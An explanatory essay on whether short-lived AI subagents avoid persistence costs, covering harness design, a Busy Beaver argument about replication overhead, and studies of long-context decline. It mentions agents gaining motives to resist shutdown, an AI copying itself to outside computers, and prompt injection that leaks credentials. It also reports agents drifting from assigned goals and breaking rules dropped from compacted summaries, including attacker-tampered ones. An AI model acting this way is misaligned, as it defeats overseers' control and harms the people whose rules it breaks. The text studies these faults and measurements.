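# Short-lived AI copies and subagents: do they avoid the costs of a long-running agent?

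## What are short-lived copies and subagents, and what can persist when they end?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a program or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes a task or somebody stops it. Developers can have one agent work on the whole of a long job for hours or days, or they can split the job and give each piece to a fresh run of the model, which does its piece, reports and ends. People call these brief runs copies, workers or subagents, and commercial coding tools now start them routinely.

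Anything that runs for a long time has to work to keep itself going, accumulates faults, and may come to have a reason to avoid being shut down. A forty-minute run is attractive because it seems to avoid these problems. Whether it does depends on what exactly ends after forty minutes, and answering that requires some knowledge of how the system works.

### How a language-model agent runs

Short-lived copies and subagents run on a *model*, a fixed file of numbers (the weights) that training produced. Using the model does not change the file. Many computers can load it at once, so one model can work on thousands of unrelated tasks in the same minute.

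An *instance* is one run of a model on one context, from its first input to its end. The context is the text the model works from: the task, the standing instructions, the conversation so far, the commands the model has issued, and their results. The *context window* limits how much of this text an instance can use at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a study of coding agents, treats the window as working space for the model's next decision, not as an archive of the whole run.

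The model remembers nothing between steps. According to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how coding assistants manage their context, the client program rebuilds the whole context for every call from the instructions, tool descriptions and full message history. The provider's computers process all of it, return a response and keep no state for the next call. The client then adds the response to the history and sends everything again. An agent that has "run for three days" is therefore a long series of separate computations connected by a growing text. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes the puzzle of what such an agent is to this statelessness, because the system has to rebuild the agent's identity from text on each call. A rule that has dropped out of the text doesn't affect the next step, unless training happened to leave a similar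 disposition in the weights.

The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. It gives the model tools, stores its files, decides what goes into the context, and starts and stops instances. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agent research, describes the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which actions have consequences, and U is the person or institution that grants the authority to act. Stopping an instance ends one run of M and leaves H, E and U as they were.

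A *memory store* is any file, note or database that outlasts an instance and that later instances can read. Some designs keep nearly everything there. *InfiAgent* (2026), for example, treats the files in the agent's workspace as the authoritative record of progress. At each step, a fixed procedure builds a small context from those files and the last few actions, ignoring the rest of the history. The files can grow without limit while the context stays short. Such an agent could lose its entire context at any moment and carry on, so the running instance is close to disposable.

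### Copies, subagents and the handoff

A *short-lived copy* is an instance of the same model that is started for a bounded task and ended when the task is done. A *subagent* is an instance that another instance starts to do part of its task. An instance can be both, but a subagent that runs on a cheaper model than its parent is not a copy, and a copy that a scheduling program starts every night is not a subagent, because no other instance started it. An *orchestrator* is the instance that divides a task, starts subagents and combines their results. In a *handoff*, one instance passes the task, rules and findings to another.

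Anthropic's manual page *Create custom subagents*, as of July 2026, describes how subagents work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context window and does not see the parent's conversation or the files the parent has read. The parent writes it a message describing the task, and the harness adds some standing material, usually including the project's written instructions. The subagent then works separately and returns only its final report. Everything it read and tried along the way stays out of the parent's context, which is the main reason for using a subagent.

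So the handoff is written text, and it can leave things out. Two built-in subagents, one for searching code and one for planning, skip the project's instruction files to run fast. If a rule needs to reach them, such as an order to ignore a certain folder, Anthropic advises users to have it restated in the task message.

By default, a subagent inherits most of the parent's tools and its permission settings. The user can restrict these, but if the parent runs in the mode that skips permission prompts, the subagent does too, regardless of its own settings. Subagents can also start other subagents, up to a fixed limit of five levels. A variant called a fork receives the parent's whole conversation instead of starting fresh, and is the closest to what most people would call a copy.

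A subagent's history and notes can persist after it ends. Claude Code keeps a transcript of each subagent for 30 days by default, and most kinds can resume from it where they stopped, with their full history. The user can also give a subagent a memory directory. The harness then loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the directory's main file, whichever comes first, into every new run and instructs the subagent to keep the file up to date.

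### One project, done twice

Suppose an insurance firm wants an old billing program rewritten in a modern language. The firm gives an AI system three days, a key to its code repository, and two rules: don't change how amounts are rounded, and don't access the live customer database.

In the first version, a single agent starts on Monday morning. It reads the code, writes a plan, and rewrites and tests one module after another. By Monday evening its history no longer fits in the context window, so the harness has the model summarize it and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. By Wednesday the agent is working from summaries of summaries and any files it wrote. It finishes that afternoon, and the harness stops calling the model.

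In the second version, an orchestrator reads the code on Monday morning, divides it into twenty modules and writes a handoff for each. Subagent seven gets the module for late fees. It works for forty minutes, discovers that late fees and taxes round in different directions, rewrites the module accordingly, sends back a ten-line report and ends. If the report mentions the rounding, the orchestrator can warn the subagent that has the tax module; otherwise the discovery stays in a transcript that probably nobody opens. On Wednesday the orchestrator joins the twenty modules and finishes.

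| | When the single agent finishes on Wednesday | When subagent seven finishes on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged, and in use elsewhere | Unchanged, and in use by the orchestrator and the other subagents |
| Context | No longer active; the harness may keep a log | No longer active; a ten-line report remains in the orchestrator's context, and a transcript on disk |
| Files | The new program, its tests, the agent's notes | One rewritten module, its tests, any notes |
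| Credentials | The key works until it expires or the firm revokes it | The key still works, and other instances are using it |
| Goal | Finished, unless the firm asks for more | Still active in the orchestrator and in the other handoffs |

By Wednesday evening, the two versions have left nearly the same things behind. They differ most on Monday, when subagent seven ends but the rest of the system keeps working on the same job, with the same key and a record of what the subagent found.

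The orchestrator also ran for three days, so the second version still contains a long-running agent, though one that reads less and delegates more. A developer can shorten the orchestrator's run too. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores the complete event log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The project can therefore continue for three days without any process running that long.

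Credentials can also outlast a session. Anthropic's earlier design kept access tokens in the same container as the code that the model wrote and ran. An attacker who hid instructions in text that the model read could try to make it reveal the tokens. If that worked, the attacker could use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Ending the session that leaked them would not have helped much, because stolen tokens would work equally well in the next one. Anthropic now keeps the tokens where code in that container can't reach them.

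### Instance, stored state and goal

"Persistence" can mean at least three separate things. An instance persists if a single run continues with the same context. Stored state persists if files, logs, permissions or outside effects remain for later instances to find. A goal persists if something in the system, or someone directing the system, keeps pursuing it. *System-level persistence* means that a goal, project or record continues across instances, even though each instance ends.

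An instance, its stored state and its goal can easily persist separately. When subagent seven ended, the stored state and the goal remained. A nightly job that starts with the same instruction and an empty memory keeps the goal but not the stored state. If the firm had told its single agent on Tuesday to drop the billing program and write a manual, the instance would have continued with a different goal. An abandoned project folder is stored state with no instance or goal.

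Recent work on agents has mostly stopped focusing on the individual instance. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) define always-on agents by the state they retain and explicitly reject continuous running as the test. By their definition, an agent that wakes once a day and acts on yesterday's notes is always on, while one that runs without pause but wipes its state between requests is not. An always-on agent must have an identity that the system can recover after a restart, have durable state that it owns and can change, and use that state in later action. Subagent seven alone doesn't meet these conditions, but a billing system that keeps a shared memory directory and has next month's subagents read it would, even if no instance ever lasted an hour.

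Stored state is also wider than memory in the everyday sense. Ding and colleagues count lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials, and conditions that will trigger a later action. They add outside effects such as payments and sent messages, which the agent no longer controls but which somebody must be able to trace back to the record that authorized them. Zhu and Cai break persistence into six kinds, and all six could turn up in the billing project:

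- interaction persistence, where the conversation carries over from turn to turn;
- task persistence, where work can pause and resume;
- episodic memory, the stored observations from earlier work;
- skill persistence, such as a script for testing modules that later instances reuse;
- environmental persistence, where the repository stays changed when no agent is looking at it;
- authority persistence, where the key goes on working after the job that needed it.

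They argue that lasting permission is a different kind of risk from lasting memory, and that a developer should report each kind by name rather than call a system "long-term". That seems right, and it applies to short-lived systems too, because calling a subagent "disposable" doesn't specify which of the six kinds the developer has eliminated.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, leave the model out of their definition of a persistent agent. They define it as P = (I, M, B), where I is an identity record, M is a private memory, and B is a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, harness and machine can all be replaced. When they moved one established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and to other hosts and chat services, it kept its identity record, memory, code version and task history. They claim only mechanical continuity, not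 that the agent behaved the same afterwards.

If someone runs the same saved agent on two servers, both copies have the same name and past, and nothing in either copy determines which may act. Zhao and Zhao address this with an authority record that at most one cooperating run can hold at a time. They acknowledge that their scheme cannot enforce this limit on a detached copy that has its own working credentials.

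Goals are harder to locate than files because the same goal can exist in several places. The firm's goal of getting a new billing program exists in its managers' minds, the orchestrator's context, twenty handoffs and perhaps a task file. If the managers cancel the project but the task file still lists it as open, an instance that reads the file next week will resume the work. Training may also have given the model lasting dispositions, which would be in the weights and therefore present in every instance, however briefly it runs.

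Goals also differ in how long they last. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a long-horizon task from a long-lived setting. A long-horizon task has one objective and ends when that objective is met, even if the work takes days. A long-lived setting consists of the users, rules, decisions and procedures that outlast any single task and shape later ones. Rewriting the billing program is a long-horizon task, but keeping the firm's billing correct from year to year is work that no subagent finishes, and it belongs to a long-lived setting.

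What a model's "I" should refer to is unsettled. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), an experimental study, works with five candidates: the weights, the instance, the model family, a goal and a preference. If "I" refers to the instance, it ends when the process ends, even if someone later replays the context, whereas an "I" that refers to the weights does not end when a subagent does.

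### What persistence might cost

A *persistence cost* is any capability, reliability or safety that a system gives up or risks by continuing to operate. Three such costs matter here. First, a system may have to use part of its capacity to maintain itself. *You Gotta Be Dumb to Live Forever*, a LessWrong essay, gives a computational argument for this trade-off. Second, errors, outdated information and departures from the original instructions may build up over a long run. Third, an agent may acquire a motive to resist being stopped, because many goals are easier to reach if it keeps operating.

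Each of the three costs could be tied to the instance, the stored state or the goal, and the effect of a short life depends on which. A fault that exists only in one instance's crowded context disappears when that instance ends, but if the instance has written the fault into a shared file, later instances can still pick it up. Splitting the work also adds problems that a single agent does not have, such as handoffs that can omit a rule and more running instances for people to supervise. The question is therefore which costs a short life removes, which it only moves to another part of the system, and which new ones it adds.

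## Does staying in existence make a system less capable in principle?

Of the three persistence costs, lost capability has the boldest argument behind it. E.G. Blee-Goldman, who co-founded a firm that invests in very young companies, made it in September 2025 in *You Gotta Be Dumb to Live Forever*, an informal post about things that copy themselves, above all living things. The post does not discuss AI. Blee-Goldman argues that such a system must reserve part of its design for copying, and that the rest can achieve only a tiny fraction of what a system of the same size could achieve by doing its work once and stopping. If the same held for AI agents, developers would have a reason in principle to prefer agents that end.

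In a sequel, *We Die Because it's a Computational Necessity*, Blee-Goldman concedes that the first post had many errors, reworks much of it, and warns that the new version may also be wrong. The original is still worth following step by step, because its core mathematics is sound and the problem is what that mathematics measures.

### How much a program can do before it halts

A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a fixed list of states and an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step the machine reads one square. The symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it writes in that square, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. Some machines run forever when started on a tape of zeros, and others reach an instruction to halt. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game, in which the goal is to find the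 machine that does the most among all machines with n states that halt.

"The most" can mean either the number of steps before halting or the number of 1s on the tape at the end, which Radó called Σ(n). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains both in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020). The figures below come from his survey, except the five-state step count, which was only a lower bound until *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) confirmed it with a computer-checked proof. The last column is calculated by division.

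| States | Longest run that halts, in steps | Most 1s left on the tape, Σ | Σ with one state fewer, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 107 | 13 | 46% |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | at least 4,098 | at most 0.32% |

With six states, the longest run exceeds 2↑↑↑5. This number is a stack of exponents, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, and the number of twos in it equals the value of another stack that contains 65,536 twos.

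No computable rule can bound this growth. Suppose one gave, for every n, a number at least as large as the longest halting run. Then anyone could find out whether a given machine halts by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can settle this question for all machines, so the rule cannot exist. Aaronson also gives a proof that the longest run eventually exceeds every computable function and stays above it.

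Blee-Goldman uses a version of the game that measures programs by their length in bits on one fixed universal machine, meaning a machine that can run any program. Σ(n) is the largest output of any halting program of at most n bits, and T(n) is the largest number of steps any such program takes. In this framework, the size of a thing is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Blee-Goldman treats Σ(n) as the limit of how clever a system of size n can be.

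### What a machine needs in order to copy itself

Factories are normally more complicated than the things they make, but organisms can, over many generations, produce descendants more complex than themselves. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* recounts that John von Neumann wanted to know how complex a machine must be before it can do the same. He presented his answer in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, and after von Neumann's death Arthur Burks edited the material into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

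The obvious design runs into a regress. A machine that builds things from a blueprint needs a blueprint of itself, but a complete blueprint would have to include the blueprint, which would have to include the blueprint, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this with four parts:

- a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
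- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier and then gives the new machine its copy of the description;
- the description itself, which covers the other three parts but not itself.

The description therefore has two uses. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier copies its symbols without interpreting them. Cells use DNA in a similar way, with separate machinery for carrying out its instructions and for duplicating it.

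Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation of this self-copying plan in 1995, as a pattern on a grid of simple cells. The machine's body takes up 6,329 cells and its description 145,315, and making one copy takes about 63 billion time steps. Blee-Goldman's N is the minimum complexity that any system needs to copy itself.

N also has to cover the repair of copying errors. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that these errors limit the length of a self-copying molecule. If copying gets each of a molecule's L symbols wrong with probability ε, the chance of a perfect copy is (1 − ε)^L, which is close to e^(−εL) for small ε. A correct sequence that reproduces σ times as fast as its faulty variants can persist in the population only if σ × e^(−εL) is greater than 1, so L must stay below about (ln σ) / ε.

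With one error per thousand symbols and a tenfold advantage in reproduction, the limit is about 2,300 symbols. At 5,000 symbols, fewer than 1 copy in 100 would be perfect, and a tenfold advantage could not make up for that. Doubling the advantage raises the limit only to about 3,000, whereas halving the error rate doubles the limit to about 4,600. So a long description needs accurate copying, but the description must also include the machinery that makes copying accurate, which makes the sequence longer. Eigen's paradox is the question of how early life got past this point. In Blee-Goldman's terms, N rises with the noise in the environment, without limit near a critical level of noise.

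### The bound and the lemma

The argument can now be put together. A self-replicating system S of n bits must spend at least N bits on copying itself. That leaves n − N bits for other work, so its output P(S) satisfies

P(S) ≤ Σ(n − N).

A system of the same size that makes no copies can aim for Σ(n). The fraction left to the replicator is therefore at most Σ(n − N) / Σ(n), and Blee-Goldman's lemma says how small this can become. For any fixed overhead k of at least one bit,

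lim inf Σ(n − k) / Σ(n) = 0, as n goes to infinity.

The "lim inf" of a sequence is the lowest level it keeps returning to. The lemma means that for any positive fraction, however small, there are arbitrarily large lengths n at which the ratio falls below it.

At some lengths, the last bit multiplies Σ by more than 1,000. If it never did, Σ(n) could never exceed a constant times 1,000 to the power n. That is a computable function, and Σ outgrows every computable function. The same reasoning works for any other number in place of 1,000. A system that gives up k bits gives up at least the last one, so at those lengths it loses at least as much.

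The table illustrates this, using states instead of bits. A four-state machine that loses one state can still leave 46% as many 1s as before, while a five-state machine that loses one leaves at most 0.32% as many.

### A program that halts can run for a very long time

The lemma compares programs that halt with programs that replicate, and doesn't address how long a system lasts. The champions that define T(n) run longer than any other halting program of their size. On a computer running a billion steps a second, the five-state champion would finish in about a twentieth of a second, but the six-state champion would still be running long after the sun had burned out.

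If the harness stops a short-lived copy after a million steps, the copy can have written at most a million symbols, whatever its program. Anyone can work out that limit in advance, so a worker on a fixed time limit can't reach the largest values of Σ(n), just as a replicator can't. Taken literally, the argument supports letting a program run until it stops on its own, which is nearly the opposite of ending it after forty minutes.

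A program can also run forever without replicating itself. One that writes 1 repeatedly needs only an instruction or two, and it continues for as long as the computer does. Copying and repair become necessary when parts wear out and nobody else replaces them.

The sequel drops the contrast between halting and persisting. It models each generation of a replicator as a computation that halts and leaves behind an offspring program and some useful output. A line of bacteria and a series of subagents both fit this description, and in both cases the system persists even though each individual run ends.

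### How large is the penalty?

One objection to the lemma is that it guarantees a heavy loss only at some lengths. For Turing machines, this is a gap in what mathematicians can prove. Almost everyone would expect each extra state to make the longest run enormously longer, but as of Aaronson's survey, the best result proven for every n was only that the longest run with n + 1 states is longer than the longest run with n. He conjectured that from some n onward, the longest run with n + 1 states exceeds 2 to the power of the longest run with n. BusyBeaverWiki's *Busy Beaver Frontier*, a page that tracks his conjectures, lists no proof.

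But this objection doesn't help the replicator much. In many programming languages, a program can contain a second program as data, run it, and then compute something larger from the result, such as by counting up to 2 to the power of its output. This wrapper adds a fixed number of bits. If N is at least that number, the best program of n bits exponentially outperforms the best program of n − N bits at every length. Aaronson proves this for Lisp, and expects the fixed number to be quite small when the extra function is simple. The same method works on the type of universal machine that Blee-Goldman chose, because no valid program there is the beginning of another, so the wrapper can detect where the inner program ends. A replicator with a sizeable N therefore achieves only a tiny fraction of Σ(n) at every large length, which is a stronger result than the lemma states.

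The weak point of the argument is Σ(n), a maximum that nobody can compute and no working system comes near. Σ(n) also measures how much a machine outputs, not how useful the output is. The five-state champion shows how little the two are related. According to Aaronson, it starts from 0 and repeatedly applies one small arithmetical rule, producing 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on until it halts at 12,284. It takes 47 million steps to get through fourteen numbers. In the comments under a later post, *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion*, Aaronson (2021) calls such machines wildly atypical among both Turing machines and physical processes. He guesses that the chance of picking one at random shrinks exponentially with the number of states, but says he can't prove it.

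Losing access to Σ(n) is a bit like losing access to the largest number that anyone could name. A billing program doesn't need it.

The sequel analyzes the penalty for a system with finite memory and a time limit, and its result undoes most of the original claim. Suppose a replicator has n bits of memory and must keep N of them frozen as a record of itself. It can pass through at most 2^(n − N) configurations before it halts or starts repeating itself, compared with 2^n for a system with no such record. If the time limit is too short for either to run out of configurations, both stop at the same point and the penalty is exactly zero. If time is plentiful, the replicator can do only 1/2^N of what the other system can. The penalty rises from zero to its maximum over a narrow range of time limits between these two cases.

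For example, a replicator with 30 bits of memory, 10 of them frozen, has about a million configurations, while a rival with all 30 bits free has about a billion. Over 900,000 steps, they do equally well. Over ten million steps, the replicator does about a tenth as much as its rival, and with unlimited time it does 1/1,024 as much.

Real computers are far from the point where this begins to matter. A system with just 100 writable bits has about 10^30 configurations, and a machine going through them at a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years. A language-model agent has billions of writable bits, so its penalty for keeping a record of itself is zero under the sequel's theorem.

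The sequel tries to show that the penalty is large after all by counting programs instead of steps. There are up to 2^N times as many programs of n bits as of n − N bits, so most of the strategies that an n-bit program could carry out don't fit in an n-bit replicator, which has only n − N bits left for its strategy. That is true if n is fixed, but a replicator with n + N bits has room for all of them. If N is a megabyte and the system is many gigabytes, the extra bits add almost nothing to its size.

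The number of symbols used for copying does matter when total length is limited, and Eigen's threshold explains why it may have been limited in early life. If errors limit a molecule to 2,300 symbols and copying takes up 2,000, only 300 remain for everything else. Digital copying is far more accurate. If it got one symbol wrong in a trillion, the same formula with the same tenfold advantage would allow about 2.3 trillion symbols.

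### Output that adds up

Σ(n) counts what a program has produced when it stops, whereas a system that continues can keep producing more. If each generation of a replicator adds even one unit of output to a pile, the pile will eventually exceed Σ(n), or any other fixed number. This would take an absurd number of generations for large n, but that is no objection if we already accept absurd numbers when comparing a single output from each system.

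In ordinary work, someone who wants a firm's billing to stay correct for ten years cares about the total work done over those ten years, not which system could print the longest string in one go. A system that disappears after an excellent first week does little of that work unless something replaces it.

The claim that the cleverest programs halt also depends on how Radó's contest is scored. It excludes machines that run forever, because they have no final step to count. In the same post, Aaronson describes a variant that includes them. Each machine has one special state in which it beeps, and its score is the step of its last beep, after which it may run silently forever. With three states the best score is 55, against 21 steps for machines that must halt, according to an enumeration by Nick Drozd, a reader of Aaronson's blog. With four states it is at least 32,779,478, against 107. The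 scores in this variant eventually outgrow anything a computer could calculate, even if it were given all the ordinary Busy Beaver numbers. A late beep is no more useful than a long string of 1s, but programs that never halt score far higher by the same kind of measure that Blee-Goldman uses.

### Who pays for the copying?

The bound P(S) ≤ Σ(n − N) assumes that the bits used for copying and the bits used for work are separate. Blee-Goldman does not prove this, and it isn't obviously right. Von Neumann's constructor can build anything it has a description of, so a replicator could use the same constructor to copy itself and to make useful things. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann wanted machines that could perform arbitrary useful tasks as well as reproduce. If copying and work share parts, subtracting all of N wrongly excludes parts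 that also do useful work.

N also depends on what the surroundings provide. A universal machine could have a built-in instruction that prints out whichever program is running. A program on that machine could copy itself with one instruction, because the machine's designer would already have done the rest. The theory allows this choice of machine. It treats program lengths as meaningful only up to a constant that depends on the machine, and N is itself a constant.

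Sol Spiegelman's experiment in the 1960s gives a biological example. He put the RNA of a small virus, about 4,500 nucleotides long, into a solution containing raw material and the enzyme that copies the RNA. After some copying, he moved a little of the RNA to a fresh tube, and he repeated this many times. Shorter strands copied faster and crowded out longer ones. After 74 generations the RNA was down to 218 nucleotides. It could lose nearly all of its original sequence because Spiegelman was supplying the enzyme, the raw material and the clean tubes. Replication had come to need very few resources, but only if one leaves out those the laboratory provided.

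AI instances are even more dependent on their hosts. An instance contains no machinery for making another instance. When an orchestrator starts a subagent, it issues a request, and the harness and the provider's computers do the rest. They load the weights, find memory for the context and route the output. Error-correcting hardware protects the files, and people replace failed disks, pay for electricity and keep the buildings cool. In von Neumann's terms the data centre is the factory, more complicated than what it produces, and an instance never has to reach the threshold N because nothing requires it to reproduce unaided. (An AI system that copied itself to outside computers without permission would have to supply more of this itself, though it would still be using hardware that other people had built.)

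So the overhead has moved to the host. The sequel includes a small calculation of when this arrangement is worthwhile. It compares a population of workers that each carry copying machinery with a single protected copy that carries the machinery and produces workers without it. Suppose that the useful part of a worker takes 70 units of resources, the copying machinery takes 30, and 100,000 units are available. If every worker carries both parts, there is enough for 1,000 workers. If a central copy that takes 100 units does all the copying, the rest is enough for about 1,427. The gain is modest, and it depends on coordination using few resources. If directing the new workers and collecting their results takes 30 units per worker, there is enough for only 999, and the advantage is gone.

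This does not give short-lived agents an edge over long-running ones, because a long-running agent doesn't carry the copying machinery either. In the insurance firm's project, neither the single agent that worked from Monday to Wednesday nor subagent seven, which ran for forty minutes, had to reproduce itself, repair its weights or maintain its hardware. The same data centre did this for both. All of Blee-Goldman's N lies outside both versions of the project, so a shorter life doesn't save any of it.

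The three-day agent did have to keep its own work in order with notes and summaries, and this maintenance used tokens and time that could have gone into rewriting modules. But the split version also has upkeep, in its twenty handoffs and the reports that come back. Which version uses more has to be measured. The overhead might be five percent or fifty, and we can't derive the figure from a theorem about uncomputable functions.

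### The comparison with a disposable body

Biology has a better-known theory about the trade-offs of lasting, and it fits short-lived workers more closely than the Busy Beaver does. In 1977 Thomas Kirkwood proposed what became known as the disposable soma theory of ageing. The soma is the body apart from the germ line, the cells that pass genes on to offspring. Keeping cells accurate and repaired takes energy that an animal could otherwise use to grow and reproduce. In the wild, most animals soon die of cold, hunger or predators, so the energy needed to maintain a body that could last for centuries would mostly be wasted. Natural selection therefore favours maintaining the germ line well and the body only adequately, so the body ages.

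The sequel goes further, arguing that complex organisms need disposable bodies because only a cell that destroys part or all of its own DNA can do certain useful things. Some immune cells cut up and rearrange part of their DNA to make new antibodies, permanently losing the pieces they discard. The red blood cells of mammals eject their nucleus to make room for haemoglobin. A cell that had to pass on an intact genome could do neither. The sequel extends this argument to AI, predicting that an advanced system will have to keep its core algorithms frozen and send out "mortal" sub-agents to do the dangerous exploring. Blee-Goldman says that this need not bear on arguments about safety.

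Today's agents already work this way, with fixed weights and instances that end. An instance can fill its context with failed attempts or wreck its temporary workspace, and the next instance still starts from the same weights. This is an advantage of disposable workers, and it holds despite all the objections to the Busy Beaver argument. But the design of today's agents does little to confirm the prediction, because engineers have ordinary reasons to keep the weights fixed, such as letting many users share one file. A single long-running agent also has fixed weights, so it has the same protection.

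Kirkwood's theory applies less well to AI agents. It depends on animals having a single energy budget, in which energy spent on repairing the body can't be spent on offspring. An instance doesn't give up any of its own tokens to preserve the weights, and skimping on its upkeep would not produce more copies of the weights. A company does have to divide its money between maintaining data centres and running agents, but it faces that trade-off whether the agents run for minutes or for weeks.

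Animals and subagents also end for different reasons. An ageing body fails because repair has fallen behind damage. The harness stops calling a subagent's model because the job is done. The subagent hasn't worn out, and the harness could often resume it later from its transcript. Long contexts cause their own problems, but a subagent can start again with a clear context, whereas an animal can't clear its accumulated damage that way.

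The biological comparison is most misleading about inheritance. What a body learns or suffers in its lifetime mostly stays out of the germ line, so its offspring don't inherit its scars or bad habits. AI instances can pass such things on more directly. A subagent can't alter the weights, but it can write to a memory store, and the next instance may read what it wrote and act on it within minutes. Developers may also train a later model on transcripts of old runs, in which case the behaviour of short-lived subagents does affect that model's weights.

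## What goes wrong in long runs, and does starting afresh fix it?

Practical experience may give developers a good reason to keep agents short-lived, though computability theory does not. Companies noticed early that chatbots can get worse as a conversation goes on. When Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023, some held very long conversations in which it professed love or made threats. Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and limited each session to five turns, after which the user had to clear the context and start again. It began to relax the limit within a week.

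OpenAI described a more serious version of the problem in August 2025, in a statement about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The company said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as an exchange gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but later, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

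Neither company published measurements with these statements. Researchers have since measured several faults that worsen as a run gets longer, and a fresh start helps with some much more than others.

### Worse use of a long context

Models usually do worse at the same task when the context around it is longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when a model could retrieve everything relevant, its performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, well within the length it was supposed to handle. Extra text also seems to make models think less. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), four models scored 9% to 15% lower on competition mathematics problems that came with a longer context, and models wrote up to 74% fewer tokens of reasoning. (A token is a word or part of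 a word.)

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them answered questions about documents less accurately at the greater length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that recall stays fairly steady between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but that models get worse at tracking something that changes. A three-day billing agent needs tracking more than recall, because it has to know which modules it has already rewritten and which tests now pass.

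Agents also write much of their own context, including a record of what didn't work. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four models that searched the web or a document collection for answers to hard questions. As the runs got longer, the agents more often gave up or submitted a wrong answer that they had expressed doubts about, and this happened long before the context window was full. On one benchmark, two of the models ended more than half their runs this way. Prompting the agent to keep searching barely helped. For Qwen3.5, it reduced the share of such runs from 53.4% to 53.0%.

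Changing the context helped much more. Xia and colleagues tried discarding old search results, summarizing them, and giving searches to subagents with their own contexts. These methods raised Qwen3.5's average accuracy from 54.4% to 59.3–64.9%, and GLM-4.7's from 51.8% to 57.5–60.4%.

This is good evidence for clearing the context, although the agents also did a lot more work. On the same benchmark, Qwen3.5 made about 57 tool calls per question with subagents and 22 without them. Xia and colleagues also ran the ordinary agent several times and discarded the runs that ended with the agent giving up or unsure. On the benchmarks where such endings were less common, this worked at least as well as managing the context, for the same number of tool calls.

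Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that shortening the context can make performance worse. Nine models, most of them now old, worked through artificial tasks such as updating account balances. Each doubling of the number of operations reduced the odds of success by about a third when the full history was in context, and by half when the history was shortened and a record of the current state was carried forward.

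These findings are compatible because a search agent's failed queries are mostly clutter, whereas a model updating a balance may need its earlier calculations. Clearing the context helps if the deleted text was useless, but the harness can't always identify useless text.

### Goal drift, and how a new agent can inherit it

In *goal drift*, an agent's behaviour gradually departs from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated stock market. The agent manages a fund under standing instructions, such as to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then receives news stories and emails that push it towards profit, but nobody orders it to change its goal. The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much less of its budget the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal than it does without this pressure.

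All four models drifted to some extent. When the instructions stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions lowered the scores considerably. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context.

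*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted again, but the others held to their goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. These results alone would suggest that drift is a fault of older models.

But Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The original goal was still in the instructions, and the history of the run was in the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting the fund back to it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant to drift across the experiments.

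The models that took over hadn't been running for long, and they hardly drifted on their own. They picked up the drift from the text they inherited. A subagent that starts with only the original instruction would avoid this, but a fork that receives its parent's whole conversation or a run that resumes from an old transcript might not. It is unclear how common the problem is outside a trading game. Menon and colleagues also tried a hospital emergency room and found that the effect depended heavily on the setting.

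### What a summary leaves out

A long-running agent already gets a partial fresh start whenever the harness compacts its history into a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow rules afterward. In each scenario, the agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, does a long stretch of harmless work, and then gets a request that the rule forbids. With the full history in context, none of the seven models broke the rule. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases.

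The agents broke rules because their summaries had left those rules out. In a follow-up with five of the models, which included summaries that an attacker had tampered with, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 38% of the rules it had dropped. Chen also swapped summaries between models, and GLM-5.1 went from breaking the rules in 7% of cases with its own summary to 53% with one written by DeepSeek. A new agent that started from the bad summary would have the same problem as the old one.

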